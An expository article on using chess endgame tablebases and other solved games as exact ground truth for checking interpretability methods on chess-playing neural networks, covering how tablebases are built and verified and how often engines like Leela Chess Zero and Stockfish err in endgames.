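# Chess endgame tablebases and other solved games as tests of neural network interpretability methods

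## What it takes to check an explanation of a network

A neural network takes numbers that describe an input and computes numbers that represent an answer. It does this in layers, each of which multiplies and adds the numbers it receives and passes the results on. Researchers call these intermediate results activations. Training automatically and repeatedly adjusts the multipliers, called weights, until the answers improve, but nobody writes down what a given activation is for. Interpretability is the field that tries to work out afterwards which parts of an input a network responds to, what its activations represent, and what steps lead to its output.

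An interpretability method nearly always returns something, perhaps a heat map or a label for a group of activations, and the result usually looks sensible. That is weak evidence that the explanation is faithful, meaning that it accurately describes what the network does. Faithfulness is hard to check because, for a network that sorts photographs or writes text, there is normally no independent record to compare the explanation with. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021), a study of the network inside DeepMind's chess program, cites earlier work in which explanations of a trained network and an untrained one were visually indistinguishable, even though the untrained network had learned nothing for an explanation to describe.

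Researchers often rely on human judgment. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), three chess players scored features from inside a chess network from 1 to 5 on how consistently each one activated and how complex it was. The paper also used rule-based statistical tests. Chess allows such tests because a few lines of code can determine whether a bishop attacks a given square, while no comparable check exists for whether a sentence is sarcastic.

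A chess endgame tablebase is a database that gives the exact result under perfect play of every position with a given small set of pieces. Programs build tablebases by working backwards from checkmate, and existing ones cover positions with up to seven pieces, including kings. For the positions it covers, a tablebase provides complete task ground truth (what is true of the game or puzzle). It has no information about mechanism ground truth, which is the set of internal steps that actually produce a network's output.

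Two networks can choose the same moves but compute them differently. In *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games*, Garrido Merchán (2026) had language models write every weight of small game-playing networks, with no training. One of the games is Nim, in which players take objects from piles. The player to move is losing exactly when the bitwise exclusive-or of the pile sizes is zero, meaning that when the sizes are written in binary, every column has an even number of ones. The Nim network applies this rule and stores no positions. Garrido Merchán points out that a table with one row per position is also a feed-forward network, and the paper includes such tables for two chess endgames. A table filled with the Nim network's moves would agree with that network on every position. The statement "this network computes an exclusive-or" would be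 true of the Nim network but false of the table, and even a complete list of correct moves could not be used to distinguish them.

### Two outputs and four families of method

Chess networks typically output a policy, which gives a probability for each move, and a value, which estimates the result. Maia-3, a network that imitates human players at a chosen skill level, produces both in a single pass over the 64 squares. Its policy covers 4,352 possible moves, according to *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026).

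Either of the network's outputs can be wrong, and catching the error requires only the task's ground truth. In one puzzle from *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), the chess engine Stockfish finds a forced mate that starts with a queen sacrifice, but the network under study estimates the chance of winning at 12.3 per cent before the sacrifice and 100 per cent after it. Explaining how a network produces such estimates is a separate task, and the methods for it fall into four families.

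Attribution (or saliency) methods score how much each part of the input contributed to an output. In chess, they usually give each piece a score. The crudest way to compute that score is to remove the piece from the board and measure how far the probability of the chosen move falls.

A probe is a small classifier trained to detect a chosen concept from a network's activations. For example, to test whether a network encodes the presence of passed pawns, a researcher records its activations on positions with and without them, then trains the classifier to tell the two groups apart. If the classifier also does this well on new positions, the activations contain that information in a form it can use.

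Researchers who use feature dictionaries don't choose the concepts beforehand. They usually train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to reconstruct the first network's activations from a few features in a large dictionary. They then have to work out what each feature stands for, often by looking at the game positions that activate it most.

Circuit analysis looks for a subset of components and connections that carries out a particular computation. Its evidence comes from interfering with the network, either through ablation, which removes or zeroes a component, or through activation patching, which replaces an activation with one from another input. For example, Litman ablates each of Maia-3's 128 attention heads (the parts that move information between squares) one at a time and records how much a move's raw score changes.

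### How much of a game a solution covers

Task ground truth comes in different amounts. In a finite two-player game with no chance and no hidden information, every position $p$ has a definite value under perfect play, and the definition works backwards from the end. Takizawa (2024), in *Semi-Strongly solved*, writes it as

$$V(p) = \begin{cases} \text{value}(p) & \text{if the game ends at } p \\ \max_m \, -V(p \cdot m) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

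where $m$ runs over the legal moves and $p \cdot m$ is the position after the move. $V$ always takes the side of the player to move, hence the minus sign: a position worth +1 to the opponent is worth −1 to the player who has just allowed it. A move is perfect when $-V(p \cdot m) = V(p)$, that is, when it gives nothing away. Garrido Merchán checks six of ten hand-written networks against this condition at every reachable position, as many as 104,399 of them in one game.

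Solving a game means establishing $V$. The three standard degrees of solving, which go back to the computer scientist Victor Allis, differ in how many positions the solution covers.

An ultra-weak solution gives the value of the starting position and possibly nothing more. For example, we know the first player can always win Hex, a game about connecting opposite sides of a board, because if the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could steal it. This proof doesn't show what the first player's winning strategy is, and nobody knows one for large boards.

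A weak solution also gives a strategy that achieves the game's value from the starting position. Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues proved in this way that checkers is a draw (*Checkers Is Solved*, 2007). Their program can get at least a draw against any opponent, with either colour. But if one side makes a losing mistake, the stored proof may not show how the other side should win, because proving the draw did not require a winning line.

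A strong solution covers every position that legal play can reach. Böck (2025) produced one for Connect Four in *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 Connect-Four on Consumer Grade Hardware*. Its table of wins, draws and losses takes up 89.6 gigabytes and took 47 hours to compute on a single processor core.

Allis's definitions of weak and strong solutions also require the strategy to run on reasonable computing resources. Without that clause, chess would count as solved, since searching every line of play to the end works in principle. Schaeffer, Björnsson and colleagues make this point in *Solving Checkers*, an earlier paper from the same project, and list six-piece chess endgames among the strongly solved games.

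A strong solution is better than a weak one for testing interpretability methods. Probes and ablations need thousands of positions, including odd ones that no good player would reach, and often need pairs that differ in a single detail. A weak solution may not cover those positions. Takizawa defines a solution between weak and strong that covers only the positions that can arise while at least one player sticks to the solver's perfect moves. Even this is 9,074 times smaller than a published strong solution for Connect Four, which suggests that the vast majority of positions arise only after both players have departed from those moves.

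Nobody has solved chess as a whole in any of the three senses, but its small endgames are fully known. The checkers proof also includes a fully known set of endgames, covering all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces. Less is known about Othello, a popular game for training small networks to analyse. *Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) established that perfect play leads to a draw, which is a weak solution. Takizawa (2024) attempted a strong solution on a reduced 6 × 6 board but ran out of storage after more than four trillion positions. Tests on Othello networks therefore rely mainly on exact knowledge of the board and the legal moves, and much less on knowledge of who is winning.

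### A king, a pawn and three questions

Suppose the White king is on e5, a White pawn is on e4 and the Black king is on e7. One empty square separates the kings, and because kings may not stand on adjacent squares, whichever side has to move must step aside or back. If it is Black's turn, the Black king moves, say to d7, the White king goes round the other side to f6, and White wins by eventually turning the pawn into a queen. If it is White's turn, Black can answer every attempt to get past, and the game is a draw. Chess players say that the side that does not have to move has the opposition.

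In these two positions, White wins only when White has the opposition, but White can also win without it if the pawn has a spare move. With the pawn on e3 instead and White to move, Black has the opposition. White still wins by pushing the pawn to e4, which reaches the earlier winning position with Black to move.

White can also have the opposition and only draw. This happens when the e4 position is shifted to the edge of the board, with the White king on a5, the pawn on a4, the Black king on a7 and Black to move. White cannot force the Black king out from in front of a pawn on the edge file.

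| White king | White pawn | Black king | To move | White has the opposition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e5 | e4 | e7 | Black | yes | White wins |
| e5 | e4 | e7 | White | no | draw |
| e5 | e3 | e7 | White | no | White wins |
| a5 | a4 | a7 | Black | yes | draw |

A researcher studying how a chess network handles positions like these needs to distinguish three questions, because it is easy to answer one and report the result as an answer to another.

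Here, what is true of the position can be determined exactly. A tablebase supplies the last column of the table. It has no entry for the opposition, a human idea about kings, but a short program can fill in that column from the kings' squares and the side to move.

A probe tests what information the network encodes, and the choice of positions matters a great deal. If every training position resembles the top two rows, a probe for the opposition and a probe for a White win have identical labels. They are then the same probe, and even perfect accuracy would not show which of the two concepts it had picked up. The labels differ in positions like those in the bottom two rows, which a researcher can collect in bulk with a tablebase.

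A probe might also compute the opposition itself, since the squares and the side to move are in the input and the network may simply have copied them forward. McGrath and colleagues control for this by comparing probes on the activations with probes on the raw input. Many concepts were easier to recover from the activations, which indicates that the network computes something relevant to them.

A network's activations can contain information that has no effect on its output. McGrath and colleagues say explicitly that their probes measure correlation, not causation. To test whether the network uses the information, a researcher has to change the activations so that the opposition probe flips from yes to no, while altering as little else as possible, and see whether the value output drops from a win towards a draw.

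A network could also get all four rows right without representing the opposition. Endgame manuals teach that White wins if the king reaches a key square, no matter whose turn it is. For a pawn on e3 the key squares are d5, e5 and f5, so the king in the third row already stands on one. For a pawn on e4 they are d6, e6 and f6, and the result depends on whether the king can reach one. A network that uses key squares could therefore give the same results in all four rows as one that uses the opposition and counts spare pawn moves.

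The gap between encoding a concept and using it also appears in practice. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* examines how a 270-million-parameter chess transformer (the type of network behind most language models) represents absolute pins. In an absolute pin, a piece may not move because its own king would then be in check. A linear probe identified pins much better than its baselines, including a probe trained on an untrained copy of the network. Patching activations along the pin direction changed the value output considerably, which looks like evidence that the network uses the concept.

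Two checks undermine that interpretation. A placebo direction, for the broader concept of a king in line with a long-range piece, had a larger effect than the pin direction at the same strength, although the two were nearly perpendicular. The network's recommended move also rarely changed. So a shift in the value output alone is weak evidence that the network relies on pins when it picks a move.

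### Tablebases as the standard

A few literature searches in late 2026 found no published study that uses a chess endgame tablebase as the standard for judging an attribution, probing or circuit method, though they may have missed one. The closest studies test how networks play. Haque and colleagues (2021) check the moves of Leela Chess Zero, an engine whose networks learn from self-play as AlphaZero's did, against tablebases of up to seven pieces. Garrido Merchán checks hand-written chess networks against endgame tables computed for the purpose.

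Studies that look inside chess networks tend to take their reference answers from engines. McGrath and colleagues draw many of their concepts from the evaluation functions of chess engines, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* compares the network's estimates with Stockfish evaluations at depth 20, and Litman names strong engines as the source of ground truth for a model's outputs. This is reasonable in a middlegame, where engine estimates are very good and no exact answers exist. With seven pieces or fewer, endgame tablebases give exact answers, but using them limits every test to a small and rather unusual part of chess.

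## How an endgame tablebase is made and what it leaves out

The exact answers in a tablebase come from retrograde analysis, which starts from positions where the game has already ended and works backwards, one move at a time, until it has determined the result of every position with the chosen pieces. A chess engine, by contrast, searches forwards from the current position and usually has to stop before the game is over and estimate who is better. The mathematician Richard Bellman proposed retrograde analysis for chess and checkers in 1965, and Thomas Ströhlein applied it to several small endings, including king and rook against king, in his 1970 doctoral thesis.

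### Working backwards from checkmate

King and rook against king is small enough to follow in detail. The program first lists every position. The two kings can stand on non-adjacent squares in 3,612 ways, and the White rook can stand on any of the other 62 squares, which gives 223,944 positions with Black to move. There are only 175,168 with White to move, because Black may not end a turn in check, so the rook cannot already be attacking the Black king. Hurd's *Formal Verification of Chess Endgame Databases* reports both totals. Many authors count rotations and reflections of a position only once, which makes their totals nearly eight times smaller.

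Next, the program marks the checkmates. Let $B_0$ be the set of positions in which Black is to move and is already checkmated. Two rules, which simplify Hurd's definitions, then produce all the other White wins:

$$W_n = \{\,p : \text{some White move from } p \text{ leads into } B_n\,\}$$

$$B_{n+1} = B_n \cup \{\,p : \text{Black can move, and every Black move from } p \text{ leads into } W_n\,\}$$

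$W_n$ contains the positions with White to move in which White can force mate in at most $n+1$ moves. $B_n$ contains the positions with Black to move in which White can mate in at most $n$ moves, whatever Black does.

A position with the White king on b6, the rook on c8, the Black king on a8 and Black to move is checkmate, so it is in $B_0$. If the rook is on c1 instead and it is White's turn, White can mate by moving the rook to c8, so the position is in $W_0$. One move earlier, the Black king is on b8 and it is Black's turn. The only legal move is to a8, which leads to the $W_0$ position, so this position is in $B_1$. If the White king is on b5 instead and it is White's turn, moving the king to b6 reaches the $B_1$ position, so this one is in $W_1$ and is a mate in two.

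The condition that Black can move excludes stalemates. With the White king on b6, the rook on b7 and the Black king on a8, Black has no legal move but is not in check, so the game is a draw. Without the condition, "every Black move loses" would be trivially true, and the program would record a win for White.

Rescanning the whole list in every round would be slow. *Formally verified tablebase generator in Coq*, a blog post from 2023, describes the usual shortcut: the program takes the positions it has just marked, makes moves backwards from them, and examines only the positions it reaches that way. When no more wins can turn up, whatever remains unmarked is a draw. (Black cannot win this ending. Where both sides can win, the program also runs the procedure with the colours swapped.)

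The same procedure gives each position a distance. If $d(p)$ is the number of half-moves to checkmate, where a half-move is one turn by one player, then

$$d(p) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the losing side is checkmated} \\ 1 + \min_m d(p \cdot m) & \text{if the winning side is to move} \\ 1 + \max_m d(p \cdot m) & \text{if the losing side is to move} \end{cases}$$

and $d(p)$ is infinite if the would-be winner cannot force mate. The winner picks the fastest route and the loser the slowest.

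Starting from the end also deals with repeated positions, which the definition of $V$ for finite games does not have to handle. Chess positions can recur, so a program that followed the moves forwards might loop and never reach a final result to pass back. Every win is a finite number of moves from checkmate, but a drawn game may never end, because both sides can keep moving their kings back and forth. The program therefore identifies most draws by elimination.

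In king and rook against king, White wins all 175,168 positions with White to move, and the slowest win takes 16 moves. With Black to move, White wins 201,700 of the 223,944 positions, or 90 per cent. The other 22,244 must be stalemates or positions in which Black can take the rook at once, because any other Black move leads to a position that White wins.

Hurd's results for other small endings vary a great deal.

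| White's pieces against Black's | Legal positions, White to move | White wins | Longest win, in moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| king, rook v king | 175,168 | 100% | 16 |
| king, bishop, knight v king | 10,875,504 | 99.5% | 33 |
| king, queen v king, rook | 8,952,608 | 99.0% | 35 |
| king, rook v king, knight | 10,780,728 | 48.3% | 40 |
| king, two knights v king | 11,499,304 | 0.01% | 1 |

These proportions affect how well a tablebase can test an interpretability method. A value output that always predicted "White wins" would match the tablebase on every position in the top row, and a probe for winning positions would have no other positions to separate them from. Rook against knight is much more useful, although many of the wins there probably come from capturing an undefended knight.

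Programs build a table after the tables that its captures and promotions lead to, so that they can look up the results. A capture leads to an ending with fewer pieces, so smaller tables come first. A promotion keeps the number of pieces the same but removes a pawn, so among tables with the same number of pieces, those with fewer pawns come first. Promotions to a rook, bishop or knight are rarely necessary, but leaving them out makes some entries wrong. Including them can require many more tables. According to *Op1*, an article in which the free chess site Lichess introduces its eight-piece tables, the table for king, rook and three pawns against king, rook and pawn depends on 175 eight-piece endings if pawns may become any piece, and on 8 if they may only become queens.

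Captures also affect when the program can stop. With king, queen and rook against king, White mates within six moves if it is White's turn. If it is Black's turn, mate can take 16 moves, because Black can sometimes capture the queen, which leaves White with the slower rook ending. Hurd therefore runs the computation for 16 rounds, long after the last White-to-move win has appeared.

### Distances and the fifty-move rule

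At minimum, a table stores whether each position is a win, a draw or a loss. This is enough to avoid mistakes but doesn't guarantee a win, because a player could keep moving from one winning position to another forever. Most formats therefore also store a distance, the most obvious being distance to mate. Distance to conversion counts the moves to checkmate, a winning capture or a winning promotion. Distance to zeroing counts the moves to checkmate, a winning capture or any winning pawn move.

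These distances can favour different moves in the same position. If White can either mate in two or take a rook now and mate in three, distance to mate favours the faster mate and distance to conversion favours the capture. *Data Assurance in Opaque Computations*, by Hurd and Haworth, gives an example of what happens when an engine confuses two formats. White has a king on a1 and a queen on d7, Black has a king on a5 and a rook on g4, and White can take the rook. An engine that reads a distance to zeroing as a distance to mate keeps giving check instead, because the capture starts a new count with a higher number. A tablebase determines which moves preserve a win, but which move is best depends on the choice of distance, and a network that prefers a slower win has not made an error about the result.

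Distance to zeroing is named after the move count in the fifty-move rule. Either player may claim a draw once each side has made fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, and any capture or pawn move resets the count to zero. Plain distance-to-mate tables do not account for the rule, so they list as wins some positions that a defender can draw in a real game. Chess players call these positions cursed wins for the attacker and blessed losses for the defender. FIDE, the international chess federation, allowed 75 moves in several endings in 1988 because tablebases had shown that fifty were too few, then withdrew the exceptions in 1992. The Syzygy tables, which most strong engines use, distinguish five outcomes: win, cursed win, draw, blessed loss and loss.

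Under the fifty-move rule, the result depends on the number of half-moves since the last capture or pawn move, as well as on the placement of the pieces and the side to move. When that count reaches 99, even a forced mate two half-moves away comes too late. The same diagram can be a win with the count at zero and a draw with the count at 80, so a researcher who takes labels from a table has to fix the count, most simply at zero. With four pieces or fewer and the count at zero, the rule changes no results, because no win in those endings takes fifty moves.

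### From three pieces to eight

Each extra piece multiplies the number of positions by roughly 100 or more. The counts below treat symmetrical positions as one.

| Pieces, including kings | Positions | Syzygy tables | Distance-to-mate tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 368,079 | 26 KB | 50 KB |
| 4 | 125 million | 4.3 MB | 26 MB |
| 5 | 26 billion | 980 MB | 7 GB |
| 6 | 3.8 trillion | 160 GB | 1.2 TB |
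| 7 | 424 trillion | 18.4 TB | 140 TB |
| 8 | 38,000 trillion | about 2,000 TB (estimate) | none |

A team at Moscow State University computed the seven-piece distance-to-mate tables on the Lomonosov supercomputer in 2012, but the tables have been offline since a ransomware attack in 2021. The seven-piece Syzygy tables were completed in 2018 after five months of computation. According to Lichess' *7 piece syzygy tablebases are complete*, Black can hold out in one position for 1,034 half-moves before White makes a winning capture. In another ending, White needs 656 half-moves to arrange a winning pawn advance. The longest forced mate with seven pieces takes 549 moves.

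Nobody has a complete set of eight-piece tables. Lichess now hosts a partial set, computed by Marc Bourzutschky, that covers positions where at least one White pawn and one Black pawn block each other on the same file. IRLchess' *Tablebase revelations* (2026) links to a 584-move win from the new tables, though the fifty-move rule would prevent that win.

This subset can be solved without the many endings that promotions would otherwise require. Neither pawn in a blocked pair can promote before a capture, and any capture leads to the seven-piece tables, which are complete. Every other move leads to another position with the same blocked pair. There are 120 such pairs of squares, compared with 2,256 ways to place two pawns freely. Lichess puts the total at about 500 trillion positions, only 1.3 per cent of all eight-piece positions, but about half of the eight-piece endings in actual games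 belong to the subset. It may therefore be more useful than its size suggests for testing networks that learned from complete games.

Ronald de Man, who created the Syzygy format, has written a generator that can in principle produce any eight-piece table on a well-equipped home computer. De Man, posting as syzygy in *disk-based 8-piece TB generator*, reported two finished tables in May 2026. One covers six knights against a lone king. Its files are small, at 48 megabytes for win/draw/loss and 1.8 gigabytes for distance, because the result is so predictable from the material alone. The other, four knights against two rooks, took less than six hours, but symmetry among the identical pieces makes it 48 times smaller than some other eight-piece tables. The full set has 2,520 tables, and de Man does not expect anyone to complete it before the end of 2030. Storage may be a bigger obstacle than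 computation, since hosting the set would require about two petabytes.

### How far "perfect" is earned

Retrograde analysis is exact if the program is correct, but a table with a billion entries is too large for anyone to proofread. Hurd and Haworth collected the errors that people had found. One generator, FEG, missed checkmates already on the board in endings such as two knights against king, where White can never force mate from more than one move away. Because larger tables draw on smaller ones, the bug affected seven four-piece tables, 35 five-piece tables and many six-piece ones. In 1987, a team computing a six-piece ending used hand-written chess rules in place of smaller tables that did not yet exist, and some of the rules were wrong. An early table for queen and pawn against queen was correct only if every promotion was to a queen.

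The check that takes the least computation compares each entry with the entries for the positions one move later, but it is conclusive only if the table stores distances. For example, a win/draw/loss table for two bare kings could list every position as a White win. It would pass the check because White always has a move to a listed win and every Black move leads to one, although nobody can win with a bare king. If the entries also had to contain distances to mate, the check would expose the error, because the distance must fall with every half-move of best play until it reaches zero at checkmate, and two bare kings can never reach checkmate.

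Even this check depends on the code that generates legal moves. If that code omits a kind of move, a table and a check that share it will be wrong in the same way. Eugene Nalimov, whose distance-to-mate tables were long the standard, ran a separate check on each table, but Hurd and Haworth note that the check shared 80 per cent of its code with the generator. They also say nobody had found an error in his tables.

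Independent recomputation is better evidence. When Jonathan Schaeffer's checkers team compared its endgame tables with someone else's, both sets had errors. For four knights against two rooks, however, syzygy's totals are identical to Bourzutschky's. Matching totals do not prove that every entry matches, but two programs are unlikely to reach the same wrong counts among hundreds of billions of positions unless they share a mistake about the rules.

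Hurd's tables come with the strongest guarantee. Hurd wrote out the laws of chess, without pawns and castling, as about 60 definitions in formal logic. A theorem prover, a program that accepts a statement only if it follows by fixed rules of inference, then derived each set of winning positions from the one before. It can prove, for example, that White can force mate from a given position within 15 moves but not within 14. The computation took just over five hours and covered all endings of up to four pieces without pawns. Hurd and Haworth report that the numbers agree with Nalimov's. A sceptic would still have to check that the definitions match the rulebook, but 60 definitions are few enough to read, unlike tens of millions of table entries.

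This approach has not scaled because the logical representation of the sets does not compress well enough for larger endings. The 2023 blog post instead verifies the program that generates the table, proving that a lookup returns "win in $n$" exactly when that is the true distance, and returns nothing exactly when the position is a draw. The demonstration uses a small Roman board game in which three hunters try to trap a bear. According to the post, the method in its current form is probably infeasible for chess beyond four pieces.

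For positions outside the tables, researchers have to rely on engines that search forwards, and those search algorithms have their own bugs. *Formal Verification of Minimax Algorithms* (Wesselink, Huizing and van de Wetering, 2025) uses the verification system Dafny to check several of them. The hardest cases combine a depth limit with a transposition table, a cache of earlier results that lets the program skip positions it has already searched. The paper proves one common version correct and gives a counterexample to another. The proof guarantees only that the answer is the right value, or a valid bound on it, for some permissible extension of the search tree. The leaves of that tree may hold an engine's estimates, and if those are wrong, a correct search can return a wrong verdict on the position.

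Errors in the widely used tables are probably a minor worry for interpretability experiments. Researchers are more likely to misread a correct table. Hurd and Haworth list misinterpretation among the common causes of error. One of their examples is a checkers program that lost a drawn game in a world championship because its lookup code misread an intact file.

### What the entries leave out

Tablebases assume that neither side can castle. This rarely matters in practice, because players almost never still have the right to castle so late in the game. Lichess reports that positions with castling rights make up less than 0.2 per cent of the eight-piece total. The assumption does matter in some composed puzzles, where castling is the point of the solution.

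A table entry also doesn't record how the position was reached. AlphaZero's network receives the current position, several earlier ones, the castling rights and the count for the fifty-move rule, so a researcher who takes positions from a table has to make up the rest of the input. An implausible history could change the network's activations without changing the table's result.

Tablebases also include positions that no game could produce. The longest White win in the table for four knights against two rooks starts with two knights giving check at once, which no single move can bring about. When a forum member pointed this out, syzygy replied that removing such positions would make the statistics harder to compare, and asked "where do you stop once you start removing them". A random sample from a tablebase will therefore include some positions unlike anything a network saw in training.

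### Getting concepts out of a table

A more basic omission is that tables contain values but no concepts. In the ending of bishop and knight against king, for example, chess coaches teach that White can force mate only in a corner of the colour on which the bishop moves, so the defender should head for one of the other two. The table lists more than ten million wins for White with White to move, but no entry refers to corners, so a player could follow it to a perfect mate every time and learn very little.

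In *Deriving Concepts and Strategies from Chess Tablebases* (2010), Matej Guid, Martin Možina, Aleksander Sadikov and Ivan Bratko tried to derive teachable rules for this ending. They combined a specialised search with argument-based machine learning, in which the learning program picks out examples that its current rules handle badly and a human expert explains what matters in them. The program then has to find rules that fit both the explanation and the data. Guid and colleagues call the process semi-automatic. The table could be used to check which positions win and how quickly, but the expert had to provide much of the language for explaining why. Rules for people also don't have to give the fastest win. The longest win takes 33 moves, so a student who starts with the count at zero can waste up to 17 and still mate before the fifty-move rule applies.

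Sadikov and Bratko (2006), in *Learning Long-Term Chess Strategies from Databases*, had earlier automated a different part of the work, dividing an ending into stages with different objectives. Their method uses the distances in a table to find the stages, then learns a separate evaluation function for each. A minimax search uses these functions to choose moves. The examples include king and rook against king, and king and queen against king and rook. Here, too, the aim was to reach each goal reliably, as a human expert would, and not necessarily to win in the fewest moves. The stages outline a plan, but somebody still has to describe the objective of each one in words. The argument-based method gets these descriptions from an expert.

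The Chinese board game Dou Shou Qi, which is simpler than chess, shows how much a description of a tablebase depends on the features it uses. Each player tries to move an animal into the opponent's den or capture all the opponent's animals. Van Rijn and Vis (2016), in *Endgame Analysis of Dou Shou Qi*, computed tablebases for up to four pieces and then fitted decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of simple questions, to the two-piece tables. They chose the features for these questions themselves, such as which piece is closer to the opposing den and whether it can get there unopposed. With these features, the trees reproduced all 160,068 positions in the two-piece tables without error.

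One of the features was parity, which is whether the number of steps between the two pieces is odd or even. If both players have the same animal and it cannot leap over the rivers, the game is never a draw, and parity is crucial to who wins. A player who is closer to the den can still lose, because the direct route passes within reach of an opponent who can capture the piece. Tigers and lions can reverse the parity by jumping across water, so the rules for them are more complicated.

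For a tiger or lion against an elephant, van Rijn and Vis give a simpler tree that gets 16 positions wrong, and remark that some readers may prefer simplicity to complete accuracy. Researchers can use the tablebase to count the errors in each tree, but not to decide which is the better explanation. They can likewise use a chess tablebase to measure how well the opposition or the key squares predict the result, but not to determine which of them a network uses.

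## How closely chess networks match perfect endgame play

A tablebase describes what a network computes only on positions where the two agree. Researchers therefore need to measure how often a network departs from perfect play before using a tablebase to test explanations of that network.

In *On the Road to Perfection?*, Haque, Wei and Müller (2022) compared Leela Chess Zero's moves with perfect play in three three-piece endings and six four-piece endings. They listed every legal position, counting symmetrical ones once, and kept only those where the available moves lead to different results, since the network cannot make a mistake in the others. This left 54,031 three-piece positions and 20.6 million four-piece positions. They counted a move as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss, but not if it only made a win slower.

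The weaker of the two networks had received only 60 updates since starting from random play. The stronger was the best in the same series as of May 2021. It was also larger, so training alone may not account for the difference. Each network played both without search, choosing the move with the highest policy probability, and with a search made up of simulations. In each simulation, the engine follows a promising line of moves, uses the network to estimate the value of the position it reaches, and adds that estimate to a running average for every move along the line.

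| White's pieces against Black's | Positions | Weaker network, policy alone | Stronger network, policy alone | Mistakes left after 400 simulations (stronger network) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| king, queen v king, queen | 2,055,004 | 8.5% | 0.15% | 36 |
| king, queen v king, rook | 1,579,833 | 8.9% | 0.25% | 46 |
| king, rook v king, rook | 2,429,734 | 7.3% | 0.01% | 0 |
| king, pawn v king, pawn | 4,733,080 | 10.0% | 0.44% | 423 |
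| king, pawn v king, queen | 4,320,585 | 10.4% | 0.14% | 13 |
| king, pawn v king, rook | 5,514,997 | 11.7% | 0.24% | 196 |

Across all six endings, the weaker network's policy makes a mistake in 10.0 per cent of positions, and the stronger network's in 0.23 per cent. In the three-piece endings, the stronger network's policy makes five mistakes, all in king and pawn against king, and search corrects them.

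*On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, 2021), a master's thesis on the same experiments, also reports results with 1,600 search simulations. With that much search, the stronger network makes 89 mistakes in the 20.6 million positions. The weaker one makes 79,991, more than the 47,581 the stronger network makes without search. Because the engine's near-perfect record is partly due to search and interpretability methods examine the network, the error count to use is the one for the policy alone.

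The thesis also tests a 1 per cent sample of one five-piece ending, king, queen and rook against king and queen. On these 830,716 positions, the stronger policy errs 1.86 per cent of the time, and search with 1,600 simulations reduces this to 0.028 per cent. The policy makes mistakes more often when holding draws (5.2 per cent) than when keeping wins (1.1 per cent). Haque concludes that performance declines as pieces are added. However, this ending was picked partly because it is difficult, with wins that take up to 131 half-moves, so some of the increase in errors may have little to do with the extra piece.

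### Which positions go wrong

Haque and colleagues found that the policy's error rate depended less on a position's "decision depth" than on how many positions in the table had that depth. Decision depth is the distance to mate for a won position, and the longest distance to mate after a losing move for a drawn one. The policy made more mistakes at depths with few positions, even when the win was short. Such positions may have been rare in the training games, but the team did not count them.

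Search usually corrects the policy, particularly when the win takes few moves. In one queen ending, the policy gives a slightly higher probability to a check that only draws, but the value output rates the winning check much higher, and the search switches to it after a few simulations. Sometimes the policy and the value output are both wrong. In a rook ending with a White pawn one step from promotion, both favour a king move that throws away the win, and the search needs about 12,000 simulations to find a better move.

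The search can also replace a correct move with a mistake. Suppose White has a king on a3 and a pawn on d2, and Black has a king on b1 and a pawn on g7. White wins by pushing the pawn to d4. Both pawns promote, and the new white queen's third check, from a1, wins Black's queen on g1. The policy favours the pawn move, with 35.6 per cent against 34.8 per cent for a king move that only draws. The value output rates both moves as close to a draw, with the king move slightly ahead, so the search at first plays the king move. It reaches the queen check from a1 after about 2,200 simulations and settles on the pawn move at 2,700.

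### Stockfish and Leela compared

In *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, Sadmine, Husna and Müller later tested both engines on 17 endings, sampling 1 per cent of positions for those with five pieces. Without search, Leela gave away 1.32 per cent of wins and 1.07 per cent of draws, while Stockfish gave away 1.47 per cent of wins and 1.67 per cent of draws. In the four endings or result types where they added a search of 400 positions, both engines made far fewer mistakes and Leela remained more accurate.

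Leela did better in most four-piece endings, but Stockfish did better in nine of the twelve five-piece comparisons, all of which had a lone Black pawn against two White pieces. With a queen and rook against the pawn, Stockfish gave away 0.26 per cent of wins and Leela 1.14 per cent.

The comparison between Stockfish and Leela is imperfect. Stockfish's small network evaluates positions but does not output move probabilities, so its "policy" differs in kind from Leela's. Sadmine and colleagues also set both engines to a rating of 2850. Haque notes that Stockfish, at its lower skill levels, chooses weaker moves with some probability, so capping its strength could add mistakes that do not come from the network.

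Leela's results also differ between the two studies. With king and queen against king, Sadmine and colleagues counted 173 mistakes in 18,081 won positions, while the stronger network in Haque's study made none. An error rate measured for one version of Leela therefore cannot be assumed to hold for another.

### Using mistakes to test explanations

When a network makes a mistake, an explanation that gives the correct reason for the correct move is wrong about the network. This is easy to overlook because the explanation may still describe the position very well.

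The pawn ending above is harder to interpret because the policy does choose the right move. A chess coach would explain that White pushes the pawn because the new queen will win Black's queen. There is some evidence that the network does not choose the push for this reason, since its value output hardly distinguishes the push from a drawing move, and the engine finds the win of the queen only after thousands of simulations. However, the outputs are not enough to determine what the network computes internally, and researchers have found correct moves inside Leela that its later computation overrides.

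Mistakes are also useful, because a correct account of the mechanism should predict them. The explanation "this network plays perfectly" correctly predicts whether the policy of Haque's stronger network will preserve the result in 99.77 per cent of four-piece positions, yet it fails on all 47,581 mistakes. A high overall score is therefore almost worthless as evidence for an explanation. A better test would score the explanation separately on the mistakes and on similar positions that the network plays correctly, and check whether it predicts which wrong move the network chooses. The weaker network may be the better subject for this test because it makes about two million mistakes.

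Sadmine and colleagues found a pattern that such a test could use. With queen and rook against pawn, White is attacking the pawn in 57.5 per cent of the won positions that Stockfish plays correctly, but in 87 per cent of those it gets wrong. For Leela, the figures are 58 and 51 per cent. A good account of Stockfish's evaluation should explain why its mistakes are more common when White is attacking the pawn, and should not fit Leela equally well.

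Predicting a network's mistakes would not prove that an explanation of it is correct. For example, the rarity of a decision depth roughly predicts where Leela's policy fails, but it describes none of the network's internal steps.

### Positions unlike the training games

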